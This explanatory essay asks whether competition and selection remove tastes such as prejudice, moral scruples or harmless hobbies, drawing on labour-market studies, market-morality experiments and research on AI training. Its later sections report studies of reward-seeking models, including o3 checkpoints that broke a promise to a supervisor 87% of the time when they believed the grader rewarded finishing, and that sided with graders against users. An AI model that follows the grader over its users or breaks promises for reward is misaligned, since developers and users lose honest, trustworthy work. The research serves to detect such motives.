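A company with little competition can afford to keep paying for a taste, as Goldberg's owner did when he gave up profit to employ people he liked. In *The Power to Discriminate*, Dodini and Willén (2026) asked which matters more, having few competitors for customers or few for workers.

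Dodini and Willén studied people in Norway who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and firm closures between 2008 and 2012. They matched each immigrant from a non-Western country with a native Norwegian or Western immigrant who had worked in the same occupation at the same firm for the same pay. Both then had to look for work at the same time, through no fault of their own. The non-Western immigrants were less likely to find jobs and earned less when they did, but mainly in places where a few employers provided most of the jobs in their occupation. Where many employers competed for workers, the differences were small. Competition for customers had no separate effect once they accounted for competition for workers.

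An employer who has to compete for workers can't pay a good one much less than she is worth, because she will go elsewhere. If she has nowhere else to go, he can underpay her, and selection among firms gives him no reason to stop because underpaying her raises his profit. Refusing to hire her brings him no such gain. In the Norwegian data, firms that hired displaced Norwegians but no displaced non-Western immigrants tended to get less productive Norwegians.

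The employers may have misjudged immigrants rather than disliked them. The differences in pay and employment disappeared within five years. Managers who had recently worked with non-Western immigrants discriminated less, and Dodini and Willén found no detectable discrimination against immigrants' children. They concluded that employers had started with poor information about immigrants' productivity and learned from experience. If so, the decline in discrimination is weak evidence that markets remove tastes, because correcting a false belief is easier than changing what someone likes.

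Employers might never correct such a belief if they avoid the people who could prove it wrong. Etienne's *The Persistence of Discrimination Under Competition* models employers who learn about minority workers only from those they hire themselves, and finds that competition doesn't necessarily eliminate discrimination. An em employer would be less likely to have this problem, because he could examine the records of thousands of Ines's earlier copies without hiring one.

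### Customers who share the taste

If customers share an employer's prejudice, they may pay for it instead of him. Suppose two restaurants have the same costs. One hires the best waiters who apply and serves 100 meals a day at $20 each. The other hires only white waiters, who are slightly slower on average because the owner chose from fewer people, and serves 98 meals. If prejudiced diners pay $21 for those meals, the second restaurant takes in $2,058 a day and the first takes in $2,000. Competition then favors the restaurant that discriminates, even if its owner isn't prejudiced.

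The American experiment somewhat supports this explanation. Kline and colleagues estimated an average racial gap of 4 percentage points at car dealers and related companies, 2.7 at restaurants, and only about 1 at banks. But companies in these industries discriminated whether or not the job involved dealing with customers. Managers' fear of losing customers may have shaped hiring rules for the whole company, or the industries may have different personnel practices for other reasons.

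The restaurants also illustrate that selection follows profitability, and that physical efficiency is only one source of profit. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe both the quantities producers sold and the prices they charged. This let them separate physical productivity, such as meals per worker, from revenue productivity, such as dollars per worker. They found that a producer's survival depends on both the demand for its goods and its technical efficiency. Efficient producers tend to charge lower prices, so earlier studies that looked only at revenue had mixed up the two effects and understated both.

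A value can therefore reduce output and still survive if buyers will pay for it. Ines has to charge 20% more per hour to make up for the two hours she spends playing the cello. If enough clients liked having a musician draft their contracts and would pay the extra 20%, she could compete with a lawyer who doesn't play. But her clients would then bear the cost, leaving them less money to invest than competitors that buy the cheapest contracts. Their preference would protect her playing only as long as they could afford it.

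### Scientists who accept less pay

Workers can also pay for their tastes. Some companies let their researchers choose projects and publish the results. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) examined whether biologists accept lower salaries for this freedom.

Comparing the salaries of different scientists could give the wrong idea of how much they give up to publish, because the best ones may get both more money and more freedom. Suppose a brilliant biologist can earn $110,000 at a company that forbids publishing or $100,000 at one that allows it. A less gifted biologist has the same choice at $88,000 and $80,000. Each would have to give up about 9% of the higher salary to publish. But if only the brilliant one chooses to publish, the biologist who publishes earns $12,000 more than the one who doesn't.

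Stern avoided this problem by collecting the job offers that postdoctoral biologists received before choosing one. When he compared offers to the same person, companies that allowed more scientific freedom offered less money. The result held when he left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing each person's offers with one another. Sauermann and Roach likewise describe scientists in industry as having to choose between publishing and higher pay.

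In this case, the taste need not put the employer at a disadvantage. Letting scientists publish may help competitors and take time away from profitable work, but lower salaries can cover those costs. Stern also notes that open research may help a company learn early about discoveries it can sell. A company that attracts good scientists cheaply could do better than one that pays more and forbids them to publish.

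A taste for science could even spread in an em economy. If a scientist enjoys her research enough to accept less pay, and the research costs her employer little, he has reason to order more copies of her. But like Ines, who asked for less pay because she enjoyed drafting, she can accept less only while her pay is above the cost of her hardware. If her pay only covered her hardware and publishing took up a tenth of her working time, her employer could not recover the cost of that time by paying her less.

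The biologists' salaries are also weak evidence about selection among workers. A biologist who earns 10% less may have less to save or leave to her children, but that doesn't make people like her 10% rarer the next year, because no employer is replacing her with a copy of her higher-paid colleague. Stern's results measure part of what a taste costs, but that cost affects the number of people who have the taste much less among human workers than it would among ems.

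### Tastes that cost nothing

All of these studies detect a taste through something it makes people do, such as rejecting an applicant or taking a lower salary. A taste that changes none of a firm's decisions does not show up in records of hiring, pay and closures. So there is little direct evidence on whether, for example, firms whose owners love Bach survive as long as otherwise identical firms whose owners don't.

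The Austrian start-ups come closest to providing evidence that selection ignores differences that cost little. Among firms at or above the median share of women employees, the share varied but survival time did not noticeably differ. But the share of women is an imperfect measure of an owner's taste, and some of those differences may have had small costs that were hard to detect.

A better test would record the private interests of people who run similar businesses in similar ways, and then follow them for years. If 22% of the businesses in one group and 23% in the other closed within six years, the test would need about 27,000 businesses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That one-point difference amounts to a handicap of about 0.2% a year. If a group of ems had the same handicap in each round of competition, its size relative to its rivals would fall to about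 37% of its starting value after 500 rounds. A taste could therefore look harmless in almost any study of human firms and still matter in a long competition between copies.

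## Experiments on competing people and on trained AI models

Researchers can rarely tell from the records of real firms whether competition or something else changed the owners' behavior. In a laboratory, they can choose at random who competes. Armin Falk and Nora Szech did this in *Morals and Markets* (2013), where people made decisions about surplus laboratory mice that were due to die. Each person could take money and let a mouse die, or refuse it and have the experimenters buy the mouse and look after it.

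Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* describes the three groups. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less. Another 72 people bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to split up to €20, and 72% of the sellers accepted. In the third group, seven buyers and nine sellers traded among themselves, and 76% of the sellers accepted. Choices about goods with no moral stakes differed much less between settings. *Markets Tempt* quotes Falk and Szech's finding that 22% of the traders in pairs never traded, and that 27% of people in a further test refused even €50.

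### One choice or ten

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that in Falk and Szech's experiment the people who decided alone chose once, while the traders played ten rounds. Falk and Szech classified each trader by the lowest price he accepted in any round, which makes traders look worse even if the market has no effect on them. Someone with a 10% chance of accepting a given price in any one round has a 65% chance of accepting it at least once in ten.

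Bartling and colleagues separately varied whether there was a market and how many rounds people played. Two people could split 20 Swiss francs, but if they took the money, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. In the market versions the two bargained, and in the others one of them decided for both. The table gives the percentage of people who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less for themselves.

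| | One round | Ten rounds, by lowest price | Ten rounds, by median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

The gap between 41.2% and 74.5% is close to what Falk and Szech found. But none of the differences between the two rows is statistically significant, so repetition seems to have caused the gap. Counting each person's worst round explains only part of the gap, since the median price also fell.

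About 40% of those who decided for both people ten times named the same price every time, and this group was no more willing to take the money than people who chose once. Among the rest, whose price varied, 89% would take 10 francs or less in their least generous round, compared with 42% in their most generous. Bartling and colleagues suggest that behaving well in one round may make people feel entitled to behave worse in another. They conclude only that neither experiment shows that markets erode morals, and they don't rule out that markets sometimes do.

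Christoph Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and Moral Behavior*, examined how much such results depend on experimental design. They invited research teams to submit designs, picked 45 of the 95 at random and ran them online with 18,123 people. Overall, competition made behavior less moral by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. An effect of that size would reduce the share of people who behave honestly from 50% to about 46%.

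The effect also varied a lot between designs. Huber and colleagues estimated this variation at about 1.6 times the average standard error of a single design's result, or around 0.16 standard deviations with about 400 people per design. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in more than a quarter of the designs. A single experiment with mice or leprosy patients is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

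### Changing people and replacing them

None of these experiments involves selection. People who refused the money earned a little less, but they were as likely as anyone else to remain in the population. The experiments measure changes within people, which belong to the second term of the Price equation, and exclude the first term, which measures selection. The Austrian owners who began hiring more women are a similar case.

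To study selection, a researcher would have to let each round's earnings determine who plays in the next. Suppose 59% of players always refuse to profit from harm, 41% always accept, and each player who accepts leaves 1.1 successors for every one left by a player who refuses. After ten rounds, only 36% of players would refuse, although nobody had changed their mind. Even if bargaining has no effect on anyone's morals, as Bartling and colleagues found in their experiment, a market could fill up with people who don't mind causing harm, because people who refuse earn less.

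### Models with the same score

AI models are the only existing minds, or things like minds, that people can copy exactly and shape by scoring their work. Developers first train a language model to predict text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

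Two models can get the same score in different ways. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on altered photographs, such as ones made blocky. A developer who chose among them by their accuracy on the ordinary photographs would have had no basis for preferring the ones that did well on blocky images.

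Later research found the same problem in agents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The agent had learned to run to the right, which worked as well as looking for the coin until someone moved the coin. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines how agents trained on more than 100 different sequences of tasks behave in over 250 unfamiliar environments, because nobody can yet predict well what an agent will pursue outside its training.

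Reward-seeking is harder to detect than a habit of running right. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that tries to do what they intend, so the score cannot favor either motive.

### Telling the motives apart

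Højmark and colleagues separated these motives by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy adopts the style it believes the grader prefers, it is following the grader rather than the users.

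The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then tested saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing its work.

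| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply more responsive to anything they read.

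The strength of the trend varied between tests, and the documents themselves may have influenced the model. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. But the late version's honesty clearly depended heavily on whether it expected to benefit from honesty. If an employer could change Ines's beliefs about whether anyone was testing her, the employer could use the same method to find out why she turns down bribes.

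The method measures which motive a model follows, but not why training made that motive more common. If the two motives always earned the same score, the score could not have favored reward-seeking. Reward-seeking must have either earned more on some tasks or spread along with something else that did.

### Traits that come along with a high score

The Price equation can help to separate these explanations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a version in which the members of the population are a model's possible answers. Let $s$ be how strongly an answer shows some trait and $T$ the average of $s$ over the model's answers. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step changes an answer's probability. Then

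$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathrm{E}(\omega\,\Delta s).$$

This is the earlier equation without the division, because $\omega$ always averages 1. A trait becomes more common if the answers that show it gain probability, even if the grader gives no points for the trait. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They compare it to a Soviet breeding program that selected foxes only for tameness and within a few generations also produced floppy ears and spotted coats. Among ems, a gifted lawyer's love of Bach would spread in the same way.

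In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, suggestions had almost no effect on the model's answers in the test.

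When suggestions were right 25% of the time, the habit of following them did not spread. The questions had four options, so following these suggestions neither helped nor hurt a model that would otherwise guess. When suggestions were right 90% of the time, a model that couldn't do the arithmetic could score 90% by following them. The grader never rewarded agreement as such, but agreement raised scores, so it was more like a value expressed in work than like a fox's floppy ears.

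Their second experiment comes closer to testing a private taste. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 patterns of internal activity in another small model while it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. At the start, five patterns tended to accompany correct answers, five tended to accompany wrong ones, and five had almost no relation to correctness. Over 20 training steps, the first group generally strengthened and the second weakened. The unrelated patterns stayed near their starting levels overall, though some changed temporarily. The equation's estimates of the change at each step had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes.

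This is the best experimental evidence so far that selection on output does not change unrelated traits. But it covers only a few traits in a small model, and 20 steps are too few to reveal a very small handicap.

### What more varied training favors

A trait can also spread because it is useful in more places than its rivals. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. This distinguishes a trait that training makes more common from one that it does not affect, whereas Højmark and colleagues' method identifies a motive without measuring the pressure on it. The framework predicts that, for the same total amount of training, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such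 as seeking reward.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model trains for 1,000 steps, and that a strategy's weight rises by 1% at each step in which it earns a reward. One strategy is a trick that works only for drafting leases. The other is to work out what the grader rewards. It works for any task, but starts with a thousandth of the trick's weight. If every task is to draft a lease, both strategies gain equally and the ratio of their weights never changes. If training covers ten kinds of document equally, the trick gains weight in only 100 steps, while the general strategy gains in all 1,000. The general strategy ends up with almost eight times the trick's weight, although the two score equally well on leases.

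*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to take over, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

Variety alone does not explain why a model would try to please the grader rather than its users. Trying to help users is also a general strategy, and it earns as much reward wherever the grader rewards what users want. Reward-seeking can earn more only on tasks where the grader rewards something else, which might be 2% of the total. Developers could add tasks designed to expose reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those tasks too.

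This fits Hanson's argument that changing environments favor abstract goals over habits, and has the same gap, because several abstract goals may lead to the same conduct. For ems, it suggests that varied work might favor a lawyer who wants to please whoever is paying over one who cares only about well-made contracts. The two might be equally good at contracts, but the first would do well in any trade, while the second might be careless with everything else.

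### Training a model and copying a person

One round of training can strengthen some computations within a model and weaken others, rather than choosing between finished individuals. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a description of computations inside a model that gain or lose influence through selection. Hitchhiking could be stronger among ems, because a harmless taste stays attached to a useful skill for as long as firms copy whole people.

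Unlike exact copying of an em, training also changes whatever it acts on. Soubki and colleagues had to freeze the lower layers of their model so that the same answer would always produce the same internal activity, which made the second term of their equation zero. Ordinary training does not freeze these layers, so it might erase a pattern that had no effect on the score by reusing the parts of the model that produced it.

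*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a model closer to an em market, in which humans keep or discard whole copies of an AI agent. All the copies in a lineage follow the same policy and face the same conditions in each generation, so if they all take an action that earns no reward, the whole lineage disappears. Suppose one action earns a reward in 90% of generations and another earns it in the rest. A lineage whose copies always take the first action has a 12% chance of lasting 20 generations. If a tenth of its copies take the second action, some copies will survive every generation and can multiply again. Selection can therefore preserve different kinds of conduct within one lineage, but nothing in the model similarly protects tastes that don't affect conduct.

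A model's behavior is also weak evidence that it holds values as people do. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" to mean features inside a model that shape its behavior, and explicitly does not claim that models feel desires. The late version of o3 may have broken its promises without wanting anything. If a retrained model stopped writing about music, researchers would struggle to tell whether it had lost a taste for music or only a habit of mentioning one. A faithful copy of Ines, by contrast, would at least start with whatever made the original love Bach.
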